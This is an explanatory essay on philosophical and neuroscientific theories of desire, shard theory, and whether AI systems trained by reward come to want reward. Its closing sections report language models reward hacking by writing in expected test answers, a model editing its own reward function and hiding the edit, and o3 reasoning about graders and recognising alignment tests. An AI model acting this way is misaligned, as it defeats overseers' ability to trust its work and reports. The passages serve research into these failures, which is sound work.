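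Stored predictions control some behaviour. In an older experiment, rats that had learned to find water in a maze while thirsty kept going to the water even when they were hungry and not thirsty. They ignored the food until they had eaten it while hungry. The salt experiment is therefore evidence only against the view that stored past reward explains all motivation.

It also does not separate "wanting" from "liking", because sodium deficiency increases both. When the rats tasted the salt again, they showed about 40 times as many pleasure reactions as before. Over 80% of the rats had already shown some pleasure reactions to the lever alone.

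The result is mixed for the two reward theories of desire. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the rats wanted salt as soon as they became deficient, because salt would then have produced a positive learning signal. Pober can agree only if a "prediction" of reward can be newly calculated as well as stored. His definition seems to allow this, but then a desire cannot simply be V.

It is also unclear what the rats wanted. If they wanted salt, they had little reason to nibble a metal lever, since it was not salty and nothing they had done to it had ever produced salt. The nibbling therefore fits the refined action-based definition badly and looks more like Radioman reaching for a knob. Incentive salience may usually accompany a desire and help to satisfy it without being a desire itself.

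### Pleasure as the essence of desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson gave two reasons for treating desire as a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. He thought that a mental state can be about something only if it is connected to consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire. He also thought we can conceive of creatures that feel pleased or displeased by what happens but have no disposition to act. Such creatures would seem to want what would please them.

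Morillo's version, which identifies desires with dopamine release and dopamine release with pleasure, also rests on a conceptual argument. She held that desires explain actions non-trivially and so must be distinct from them, which led her to look for desires among the causes of action.

If rats can enjoy sugar with hardly any dopamine, as the dopamine experiments suggest, then the release of dopamine is not pleasure, and Morillo's argument loses a premise. She could still claim that desires are whatever causes action, or that they are pleasures, but the evidence no longer supports both claims.

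Strawson's view holds up better because it does not depend on where pleasure occurs in the brain. It implies that the starving rats still wanted sugar, if their reactions to it were signs of conscious pleasure. This sounds odd, but Strawson's examples include people who have lost their dispositions to act through injury, and someone who cannot get up for a drink might well still want one.

The rats with electrodes are harder for a pleasure-based theorist to explain. They ate eagerly while their faces showed no extra pleasure, and perhaps more disgust. The theorist has to say that the current made them eat without making them want food more. This is possible, since electricity can also make a leg kick, but the rats were searching out and eating food, which is more flexible behaviour than a kick.

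Someone who holds a pleasure-based theory of desire might object that the experiments measure the wrong kind of pleasure. A rat's tongue movements show how much it enjoys a taste, but the theory is about being pleased that something is the case. A mother can be pleased that her son has passed an exam without feeling any sensation like sweetness. This difference limits what taste experiments can tell us about human desires for distant or abstract things. The objection does not help Morillo, who relied on the same brain system to explain why animals act.

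An older objection does not depend on experiments. People are usually pleased because they got what they wanted. If satisfying desires causes pleasure, then desires and pleasures are different things, because causes differ from their effects.

### Pleasure as information about value

Carruthers agrees that desire should be explained through pleasure, but he has a different account of pleasure. He argues that it represents adaptive value, which is roughly how good something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. Someone eating a ripe peach experiences only a certain degree of pleasantness, but that experience carries information about adaptive value, much as an experience of warmth carries information about temperature.

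Carruthers holds that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with some pleasure built into it. When someone deciding whether to go for a swim imagines the water, the parts of the brain that evaluate things respond with pleasure or displeasure, which counts for or against going. A desire can misrepresent how valuable something is, so it can be correct or incorrect. Carruthers concludes that philosophers have given desires the wrong direction of fit, and that the world must come to match the resulting intentions rather than the desires themselves.

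Many philosophers prefer to explain pleasure through desire, as an experience that a person wants to continue. Carruthers replies that people enjoy finishing an unpleasant job without wanting the finishing to continue or wanting another job like it.

The salt experiment fits this account quite well. When the lever appeared, it apparently reminded the rats of a salty taste, and their brains evaluated that taste as good before they had experienced it as good. The evaluation was correct, because salt had become valuable to them.

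Carruthers's account can also explain "wanting" without "liking", though less easily. He holds that a desire also includes an urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. The urge affects deliberation only indirectly, because holding it back can be unpleasant. One could therefore say that the electrode strengthened the rats' urge to eat without improving their evaluation of the food. If so, the dissociation is between two parts of a desire, and there may be no deep answer to which part is the desire itself.

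Carruthers also differs from Strawson in thinking that pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the signals sent from the gut to the brain about sugar and fat. This makes his theory easier to apply to rats, but it means he can't use Strawson's first reason for putting pleasure at the centre of desire.

### Addiction and blame

Terry Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory of addiction is that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to cues for it. They then want the drug more, especially when they meet a cue such as a familiar street corner, even if they enjoy it no more than before. The change in the dopamine system can last for months or years after they stop using the drug.

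Robinson and Berridge point out that only some users seem to be susceptible. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. They also report that on one day of an experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge take this to be "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The case is also difficult for action-based theorists, because the users did not believe that the button would get them cocaine.

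Arpaly and Schroeder use the neuroscience of addiction to argue that addicts deserve less blame for what they do to get drugs. Pober sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. How much blame someone deserves for an action depends on the intrinsic desires behind it.
2. An intrinsic desire for a drug is a state that makes the drug count as a reward when it arrives.
3. Addiction leaves this state alone but makes the brain predict more reward than the drug delivers.
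4. The inflated prediction adds to the person's motivation without adding to the desire.
5. So the addict deserves less blame than someone whose equally strong motivation came entirely from desire.

Suppose a drug gives Ann a reward of 4, but addiction makes her brain predict 10. Bill is not addicted, and his brain correctly predicts that the drug will give him a reward of 10. Both steal from a friend to buy the drug. They are equally motivated, but on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory Ann's desire has a strength of only 4. The rest of her motivation comes from her brain's mistaken prediction, and Arpaly and Schroeder would blame her less than Bill.

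Pober rejects the second step. If a desire is a prediction of reward, Ann's desire is as strong as Bill's, and the addiction has made her want the drug more. The argument therefore gives no reason to blame her less. Pober allows that there may be other reasons, and an obvious one is that Ann did not choose such a strong desire and may be trying to get rid of it.

On an action-based theory, Ann's desire is as strong as her disposition to get the drug, which makes her like Bill. On a pleasure-based theory, its strength depends on how much the drug would please her, so it could be weak even while she is desperate to get the drug. Carruthers could say that the pleasure in her desire overstates the drug's value, or that her urge has outgrown it. None of these theories settles whether a weaker desire means less blame.

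Pober's dispute with Arpaly and Schroeder assumes that addiction inflates a prediction of reward. Pober acknowledges that this is a translation of Berridge and Robinson's account, since they do not think that the brain structures in question compute predicted reward. On their view, sensitisation increases the pull of a cue when the person meets it, as κ does in the formula for the salt lever. Someone could then "want" a drug intensely even though her brain accurately predicted a disappointing experience. If that is what happens, the extra pull is not a prediction of reward, so Pober's theory, though designed to replace Arpaly and Schroeder's, would support their conclusion that it is not desire.

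As an alternative to incentive sensitisation, George Koob and others propose that addicts take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Wanting to stop feeling ill is an ordinary desire, so in such cases there might be no extra motivation to explain. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal motivates many people, but point out that others relapse long after it has ended.

### "Liking" in artificial learners

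Artificial systems have states that resemble "wanting", in that they make some actions more likely than others. It is less clear whether any have a counterpart to "liking". In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* (2026), Butlin asks what a state would have to do to count as an experience that feels good or bad, leaving aside whether the system is conscious.

Butlin answers that the state has to pick out something that is happening or that the system is imagining, and motivate a response that amounts to evaluating it. For example, a bad feeling about touching a bruise makes a person stop touching it, and a good feeling about a view makes them look for it again. A habit of turning left at a certain junction does not qualify, because turning left does not amount to evaluating the junction. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should influence further thinking instead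 of causing action directly.

In a common kind of training, a network receives an input and produces an output, and the training program then adjusts the network's connections according to a reward. The reward arrives after the network has finished processing the input, so it does not affect that processing. If a good or bad experience would have to occur during the processing, the reward cannot be part of one, even though it seems the obvious counterpart to "liking".

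Other designs do better. In algorithm distillation, a network receives its earlier observations, actions and rewards as input, so a past reward can affect what it does next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a network that estimates how good possible future positions are, and the program is more likely to choose moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Butlin treats these evaluations as candidates, even though the program no longer receives rewards when it plays. They are closer to Carruthers's example of pleasure in an imagined swim than to a rat's reaction to sugar, because the positions have not yet occurred.

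By contrast, some game-playing networks score each available action and take the highest-scoring one. Butlin compares these scores to feelings of motivation, since they result from evaluating the actions and the system doesn't go on to think about them. They look more like what Berridge calls "wanting".

One could object that nothing can be good or bad for a system that does not have to keep itself alive. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, which does not keep them alive, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes involved.

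Language models also have internal states that seem to evaluate things, such as the direction in Gemma's activity that Gilg and colleagues used to change its choices between tasks. Butlin notes that these states affect several kinds of behaviour, including which tasks a model chooses and whether it detects errors. But they appear to come mainly from the model's representation of the character it is playing and less from reinforcement learning. If any of these states corresponds to "liking", it may have come from human writing about pleasure rather than from the rewards the model received in training.

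## What does shard theory say a value is, and what supports it?

Shard theory describes the lasting effects of rewards on a learner. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published its main statement in September 2022. They wrote it as a theory of human values, hoping that understanding how people acquire values would help researchers give AI systems good ones. They count any contextual influence on decisions as a value, so the urge to smoke is a value even for a smoker who hates smoking. Philosophers would call most of these values desires.

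### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits, especially those in the cortex, learn from scratch. Genes set the general layout and the rules of learning, but the detailed connections start out more or less random. Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it keeps predicting what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, much as a language model does in pretraining. This gives a person a world model, which is knowledge of what exists and what leads to what.

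Their remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes build some simple reward circuitry that responds to things like sugar on the tongue. When this circuitry activates, the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that seem to have led to the activation, a process called credit assignment. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, the strengthened thoughts might include the decision to meet the friend and the idea of telling a joke.

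The first assumption is the most controversial. Pope and Turner argue for it by saying that genes cannot wire in a fear of death, for example, because each person has to learn what death is, and the concept could end up almost anywhere in the brain. On their account, genes can only make the brain respond to cruder things, such as a sweet taste or perhaps a smile, and the rest has to be learned.

### The baby and the juice pouch

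Shard theory's main example is a baby who learns to get juice. At first the baby waves its arms, gets hold of a juice pouch by luck, and drinks. The sugar activates its reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the link between seeing a pouch in front of it and reaching out. After enough repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab a pouch whenever one is in front of it.

Meanwhile, the baby has learned through self-supervision that things still exist when it cannot see them. One day it happens to turn round, sees a juice pouch and grabs it. The sugar strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, in a situation where the baby's world model includes juice behind it. Next time, the thought of juice behind it may be enough to make the baby turn.

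Planning develops in the same way. The baby can already predict some effects of its own movements. If it moves because it expects this to bring a pouch into view, and juice follows, credit assignment strengthens this use of prediction too. An older child can work out that there is juice in the fridge and that a parent can open the fridge.

These influences all grew out of similar events, in which the baby drank juice and its reward circuitry responded, and together they make up the baby's juice-shard. A subshard is part of a shard, such as the reflex to grab a juice pouch the baby sees. A shard's context is the set of conditions that activate it, which can include thoughts as well as sights. Shards are usually most active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened them.

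When several shards are active, each "bids" for some plans and against others. The juice-shard bids for a trip to the kitchen if it influences the child's planning in ways that have previously made plans involving juice more likely, for example by bringing the fridge to mind.

Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents, although the theory can make them sound like small people inside the head. A simple shard does no planning of its own, and Turner doubts that even an advanced one has a private world model. According to LessWrong's overview, though, some shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with one another. This might explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement.

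### Why the juice-shard bids for juice

Pope and Turner argue that the baby learns to want juice, not the reward activation that comes from drinking it. Credit assignment could only strengthen what was going on in the baby's head at the time, which concerned pouches and juice, and the baby did not know it had reward circuitry. The juice-shard therefore bids for plans that lead to juice according to the world model.

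Suppose the baby grows up to be a neuroscientist who still loves juice, and a colleague offers to stimulate her reward circuitry directly with an electrode, which alignment researchers call wireheading. The stimulation would produce a stronger reward signal than juice ever has, but she would evaluate the offer with her current shards, and the plan contains no juice. If she is reflective, she can also predict that the stimulation would strengthen whatever thoughts led her to the electrode, making her care more about the electrode and less about juice. Her juice-shard would then weigh against the plan. Similarly, many people avoid cocaine because they expect that trying it would make them want it.

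The argument depends on her considering the plan before she tries it. If someone stimulated her brain without asking, credit assignment would probably give her a new shard that bid for more stimulation. She might also already have a shard for feeling good, because a person can notice a pleasant feeling and plan for it. The argument supports the claim that a learner does not automatically want its own reward signal, but it doesn't settle whether a particular learner will come to want it. Turner has discussed that question for AI systems in separate essays.

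### Bids and utilities

A shard also differs from a utility function. Suppose a child can either keep playing or stop and have some juice. A utility function that gives juice 5 and playing 4 makes the child choose juice every time. Now suppose the child has two shards, one for playing and one for juice. The playing shard always bids 4, but the juice shard bids 6 when a juice pouch is in view and 2 when the pouch is in the fridge. The child stops playing in the first case and keeps playing in the second, although the juice would taste the same. No single pair of utilities for juice and playing gives both results.

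Shard theory explains why the sight of a pouch should matter to the baby, because the baby was usually looking at a pouch when it got its juice. A decision theorist could instead treat "juice after seeing the pouch" and "juice from the fridge" as different outcomes and give them different utilities, but a utility function can fit any behaviour if outcomes can be divided this way.

### What the theory explains

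Many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them but give little to save children far away. According to Pope and Turner, this is because most of the events that taught people to help children happened face to face, so a visible child activates the relevant shards more strongly. Turner also reports being more inclined to make plans with friends when already with them.

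Shards can also bid to influence which other shards activate. Someone who wants to be healthy may take the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. According to shard theory, the shopper's health-shard bids for a route on which the sweets-shard stays inactive. The detour is hard to explain if the shopper has one fixed ranking, because a person who ranks health above sweets could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. Lawrence Chan pointed out in a December 2022 appraisal of the theory that a shard that never activates gets no more reinforcement, so shards that can plan ahead may gradually take over.

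These explanations are plausible, but explanations like them are easy to come up with. Evolution could also have made people care more about those nearby, and a person can reason that nobody else is there to help a child in the pond. Pope and Turner tried to show that the theory rules some things out by arguing that no ordinary history of rewards would produce a shard that makes people timid around sunflowers. One reader suggested a history that might, in which sunflowers stand for calm places far from school and work. Turner has said that because different histories can produce so many different sets of shards, the best way to refute the theory is to attack its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning.

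The sunk-cost fallacy is a more definite test of the theory. People often carry on with a project because of what they have already put into it, even when another option would now be better. A shard theorist can explain this by saying that people have often been rewarded for finishing what they started. An experiment with pigeons casts doubt on this explanation.

Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost* (2012), trained pigeons to peck a green key 30 times for food or a red key 10 times. In their last experiment, a pigeon first made 0, 10, 15 or 20 pecks on the green key and could then finish there or switch to red. For four of the birds, the earlier pecks counted towards the 30. These birds preferred the red key when they had made no pecks on the green one. After 15 pecks, they went back to the green key 88% of the time, although it needed 15 more pecks and the red one only 10. For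 the other four birds, the number of pecks still to make on the green key was random and unrelated to the number already made. These birds strongly preferred the red key however many pecks they had made on the green one.

The second group had also got food for finishing what they started, so if that were enough to create a tendency to finish, they should have shown the bias too. A shard theorist might answer that the first group learned something more specific. On this account, having already pecked the green key was a sign that food there was closer, so it became part of the context in which they went back to that key. Other experiments give some support to an explanation based on past rewards, because pigeons in them committed the fallacy only if their training had included getting food after putting effort into the more demanding option. But shard theory did not predict which lesson the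 birds would learn.

### A network in a maze

Turner later supervised a project that looked for shards in an artificial network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it brought a reward of 10. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

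The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would have been correct that often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, was correct 82.4% of the time. It made over a third fewer errors than that, which suggests that the network's choice depended partly on context, though much of the choice remained unexplained.

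The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. A planner that wanted cheese and disliked delay would care about the steps but would have no reason to care how near the cheese was through a wall. The network's behavior looks more like that of the baby who wants juice because a pouch is in view. Similar patterns appeared in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes.

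Mini and colleagues also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the network mainly, but not entirely, through the information they carried about the cheese's position.

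The researchers then set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in one channel, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers had not found. They also found it harder to send the network to places far from its usual route to the top right.

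In another test, the researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change while the network was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar adjustment for the corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. They could apply both adjustments at once without either interfering with the other, as one would expect if the two tendencies were fairly separate. However, adding the cheese adjustment did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner adjustment did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

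Turner regards these tendencies as shards. Like shards, they depend on context and respond to things that were correlated with reward in training. But the study did not follow the tendencies as they formed or show the network comparing plans. It supports shard theory's account of a baby with reflexes and a simple map better than its account of bidding. The study also concerns a small network with one task, and researchers now want to know about far more capable systems.

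### Are there shards in language models?

No study from 2025 or 2026 tests shard theory on a language model as the maze study tested it on a small network. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest in form. It describes an agent with ten values V, such as security and achievement. The context C activates these values to different degrees, and the agent takes an action A with probability P(A | C, V). This gives a clear mathematical meaning to the idea that context activates values. However, the designers took the ten values from a psychological theory, whereas shards are supposed to grow from a system's own history of reinforcement, so the agent cannot be evidence that other systems develop shards.

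Two experiments described earlier bear on the question indirectly. The mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues found are roughly what shards would produce, but they also appeared in factual judgements about cities. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma's activity favoured different tasks for different characters, so it is a contextual influence on decisions. But it looks more like a shared mechanism of evaluation that different characters use in different ways than like separate shards for separate goals.

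Anthropic's Claude expresses different values in different conversations, but this is not enough to support shard theory. A system whose only goal was to be helpful would do the same, because different people need different help.

Language models also make it harder to explain where shards come from. The baby's juice-shard exists because of rewards, and self-supervised learning supplied only the baby's knowledge of the world. But a pretrained language model can already write as someone who wants revenge or a quiet life before any reward signal has acted on it. If reinforcement learning then strengthens some of these tendencies, the definition of a shard would have to include influences that it strengthened but did not create.

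### Old ideas under a new name?

Some critics think that most of what is true in shard theory was already known, and that its vocabulary makes the earlier work hard to find. For example, research on reinforcement learning from the 1990s includes "options", which are learned routines that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. Bidding also has a close parallel in descriptions of the lamprey, a simple fish. Different regions of its brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing a predator or sucking onto a rock, and another structure lets the strongest bid control the muscles. Some readers took this as support for shard theory, but it is at most partial support, because a lamprey's tendency to flee presumably comes more from evolution than from a history of rewards.

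Fabien Roger asked what shard theory predicts that an ordinary account would not. AlphaGo learned from examples and from reward, and its network for evaluating positions is surely sensitive to context, but calling parts of that network shards might just be a convenient way of describing it. Turner has answered doubts of this kind by saying that the theory concerns where simple influences come from and how they combine into intelligent behaviour, and that it led to experiments, including the maze project, which Turner says would not have happened without it. This is a good defence of shard theory as a source of ideas, but it includes no prediction that only shard theory makes.

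A related complaint is that nobody has given bidding any mathematics. Chan noted that there was no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given system. The theory also leaves open how strong each bid is and how the planner combines the bids. Chan used a toy model to illustrate how some shards might take over. Each shard i has a strength bᵢ, and the agent follows it with probability

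P(i) = exp(bᵢ) / Σ exp(bⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator covers all the shards. If a health-shard has strength 2 and a sweets-shard has strength 1, the agent follows the health-shard 73% of the time. If reinforcement raises the health-shard to 4 while the sweets-shard stays at 1, this rises to 95%. The model is easy to test, but it omits what makes bidding different from voting. In the 2022 statement, shards influence a planner that can find a compromise, such as buying fruit, while in the toy model the agent simply obeys one shard or the other.

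### Are values inherited?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory treats the mind too much as a blank slate. He cited a heritability of about 0.4 for political values and a 2015 analysis of twin studies, which found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 human traits. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that their genetic differences account for. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. If people acquire their values from the rewards they happen to receive, one might expect genes to matter less and family to matter more.

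Pope replied that shard theory is compatible with these figures and that he had roughly guessed 50% himself. People may inherit different reward circuitry. If one child finds praise more rewarding than another does, they may grow up with different politics even though no gene specifies their political views. Miller also pointed out that heritability tends to increase with age, whereas it should fall if genes set only the early wiring and experience shapes people after that. Pope answered that the reward circuitry keeps shaping people throughout life. Similarly, an artificial learner behaves at random when training starts, and its reward function influences its behaviour more as training continues.

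These replies deal with heritability fairly well, but they make the theory harder to test, since Pope allows that it predicts no particular level of heritability. Miller's other argument was about the fear of death. The genome builds a working heart without locating anything in a finished body, so Miller saw no reason why it could not build complicated motives too. The comparison misses Pope and Turner's point, because a heart does not have to connect to a concept that its owner will learn years later. But Pope and Turner showed only that genes cannot use one particular method. Genes might still guide learning towards certain concepts, or build in responses to crude signs that usually accompany a risk of death.

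Some behaviour seems to need more than simple rewards and learning. Many mammals groom and protect their first litter as soon as it is born, after hormones have changed their brains. The rats in the salt experiment approached a lever that had previously led only to a disgusting taste. No reward had strengthened that approach, so a shard formed by reinforcement cannot explain it. A shard theorist would have to add an inherited mechanism that can change the value of a learned cue when the body's state changes.

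### From shards to goals

Context may also matter less to adult values than shard theory suggests. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compares the theory with research on learning and concludes that its emphasis on context fits conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which could make learned values less tied to particular situations. Thane Ruthenis, who is sympathetic to shard theory, raised a similar problem. A man who has enjoyed pork all his life may read an argument that pigs are sentient and stop eating pork within a week, even though any shard the argument created would be new and weak, while his pork-shard has had decades of reinforcement. A person trapped in a dictatorship can also work out which values the authorities want to see and imitate them in situations she has never met before.

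Ruthenis concluded that people must have a general planner whose job is to satisfy their shards. It might be a separate part of the brain that learns to propose plans the shards will not reject, or a coalition of the most sophisticated shards. Either way, it can reason about any situation the person can imagine, so it can overrule an old habit that conflicts with several other shards.

The planner's task is difficult because many shards are closer to reactions than to goals. The planner has to turn them into something it can pursue, which Ruthenis compares to compiling a program. Sometimes this is straightforward. Someone who likes winning and sits down to play chess will form the goal of checkmating the opponent's king. Other shards can reasonably be turned into more than one goal. A woman who is terrified whenever she sees a spider might decide that she dislikes spiders and avoid them,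 or that she has a phobia and should get rid of it. Someone brought up to keep promises and tell the truth might treat these habits as rules to follow for their own sake, or might decide that they were always ways of making people happy and start breaking promises when that would make people happier.

This would explain how a bundle of contextual influences could resemble an agent with a utility function. Ruthenis describes the planner's aim as satisfying the weighted sum of the shards' preferences, and expects that AI systems may develop similarly. But a sum requires a common scale, and comparing two shards within one person raises the same problem as comparing Nora's utilities with Ben's. The strength of the shards' bids might provide a scale, but it changes with context. A planner would set different weights in a sweet shop than in a dentist's waiting room. Two people with the same shards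 could therefore end up with different goals, depending on where they were when their planners set the weights.

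## Does a system trained by reward come to want the reward?

According to shard theory, a baby whose reward circuitry responds to juice learns to want juice, not the response. If AI systems worked differently and wanted their reward signal, they might have a reason to interfere with whatever produces it. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to tidy a room by pressing a button, which sends a reward signal, each time the robot drops a can in the bin. Someone who says that the robot gets its goal from the reward could mean any of these:

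- Reward shapes what the robot wants. The presses changed the robot, and its present tendencies are the result.
- Reward fixes what counts as wanted. The robot wants cans in the bin because having them there is, by definition, what it is to be rewarded.
- Reward is the thing wanted. The robot wants the button pressed.

If every can in training was red, the button presses might have left the robot with a tendency to collect red things. Reward would have shaped the robot's behaviour, but anyone who inferred its goal from the engineer's rule for pressing the button would be wrong. The robot would also have no interest in the button. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a related distinction between a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, and a success metric, which scores what the agent does. A reward function is a success metric, and developers have no way to put a target state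 directly into an agent.

According to Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire, to want juice for its own sake is to constitute juice as a reward, which means that the creature's representations of juice drive its learning. The creature would also want the learning signal only if its representations of the signal drove its learning too. Nor does the theory imply that the robot wants cans in the bin. A creature constitutes something as a reward through its own representations, whereas the button press depends on what the engineer sees. The robot would have the desire only if we counted the engineer as part of it.

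### Turner's argument

Many researchers expected very capable systems trained by reinforcement learning to aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this does not follow from how the training works. He was thinking mainly of methods that adjust a policy directly. In one of the simplest, called REINFORCE, each update to the network is

Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a | s)

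Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. The reward r only sets how far θ moves in that direction. A reward of 2 moves it twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves it the other way. The network need not receive r as an input. Turner therefore suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater", and wrote that it "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent.

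Which patterns of thought reward strengthens depends on what the agent was thinking. As with the baby and its juice, credit assignment strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped the agent get it. The robot was thinking about cans and bins, so it has no more reason to press its own reward button than the juice-loving neuroscientist had to accept the electrode.

Training selects for reward, but that does not guarantee that it produces agents that seek reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanied reward in training, such as reaching for red objects. This argument does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because an interest in reward would also have done well in training. Turner also noted a reason to expect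 reward-seeking. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward could help with both, whereas thoughts about walls help only with the mazes.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, assuming it keeps trying every action in every situation. A real agent that did this would soon die. Turner remarked that if the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug rewarding would eventually cross the world to take it.

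Turner concluded that reward would not be a trained agent's *primary* aim, though he expected capable agents to have some weaker desires for it. He also conceded that most people, if they had to choose between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they needed the food. This is awkward for him because his own test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. He can still say that pleasure is not the brain's reward signal.

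### Planners and fast learners

Some systems do search for reward. When AlphaGo chooses a move, it looks for positions from which it expects to win, partly by simulating games to the end and scoring each +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Developers can also have a language model write many answers, then return the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict human approval. Turner accepted that systems that plan might be different, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy without a model of the environment.

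AlphaGo is weaker evidence than it seems that a system trained by reward comes to want the reward. It searches for winning positions on a Go board, and its model of Go doesn't represent the computer that records the score. It aims at winning, which its reward function rewards, rather than at the reward signal itself.

A more troublesome objection is that a simple training method can produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network has no memory, REINFORCE teaches it to pull the left lever, and it will keep doing so indefinitely if we stop training and move the reward to the right lever. If the network can remember its past rewards and the rewarded lever often changes during training, it learns to use reward as information. When the reward moves again after training, this network might pull the wrong lever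 about five times and then switch, without any further change to its weights.

This example refutes any general claim that such training cannot produce agents that pursue reward. It is less clear whether the network wants reward, because getting the reward and pulling the lever that delivers it are the same thing here.

The disagreement is partly about what people mean by saying that reinforcement learning maximises reward. By Turner's account, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a workshop that trained systems would, by default, maximise reward even in situations unlike their training. One reader thought Turner and Bengio might mean different things, since a training procedure can search for policies that score well even if those policies don't aim at the score. Turner did not think Bengio had been making that point about the training procedure. Olli Järviniemi, who had written a favourable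 review of Turner's essay, later added that reward-seeking is very likely, in Järviniemi's view, and compatible with the essay's main point, since reward could turn out to be an agent's goal even though it isn't one by definition.

### What Turner took back

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing code that contained the expected test answers instead of working them out. Researchers called this reward hacking, and some asked Turner whether it had refuted him. He replied in December 2025 that the term covers both specification gaming and reward optimisation. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to complete a task that still scores well. Reward optimisation is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. Turner thought nearly all the observed cheating was specification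 gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

Turner did withdraw one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main aim only if the agent thought about it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. In the same way, people come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before it receives any reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly because a model might learn from this text that clever AIs seek reward, and then seek it too.

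He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it, and has said what published result would prove him wrong. A trained system, given a clear choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time in varied settings. The system must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

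As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model the chance to edit its own reward function, and says that it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports 45 of 32,768, or about 0.14%, which is still very rare. In seven of those, the model also hid what it had done. However, the model had first trained on tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. This training occasionally led it to tamper with its reward function, though nobody had rewarded tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

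### Models that think about the grader

Evidence from 2026 fits Turner's view less well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, studied the company's o3 model over a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is outside the scenario a task presents. This reasoning became more common in tests of both engineering skill and alignment, and the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which it remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks.

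In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. In the released version of o3, metagaming on this test was down from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. The model may have stopped thinking about oversight there, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

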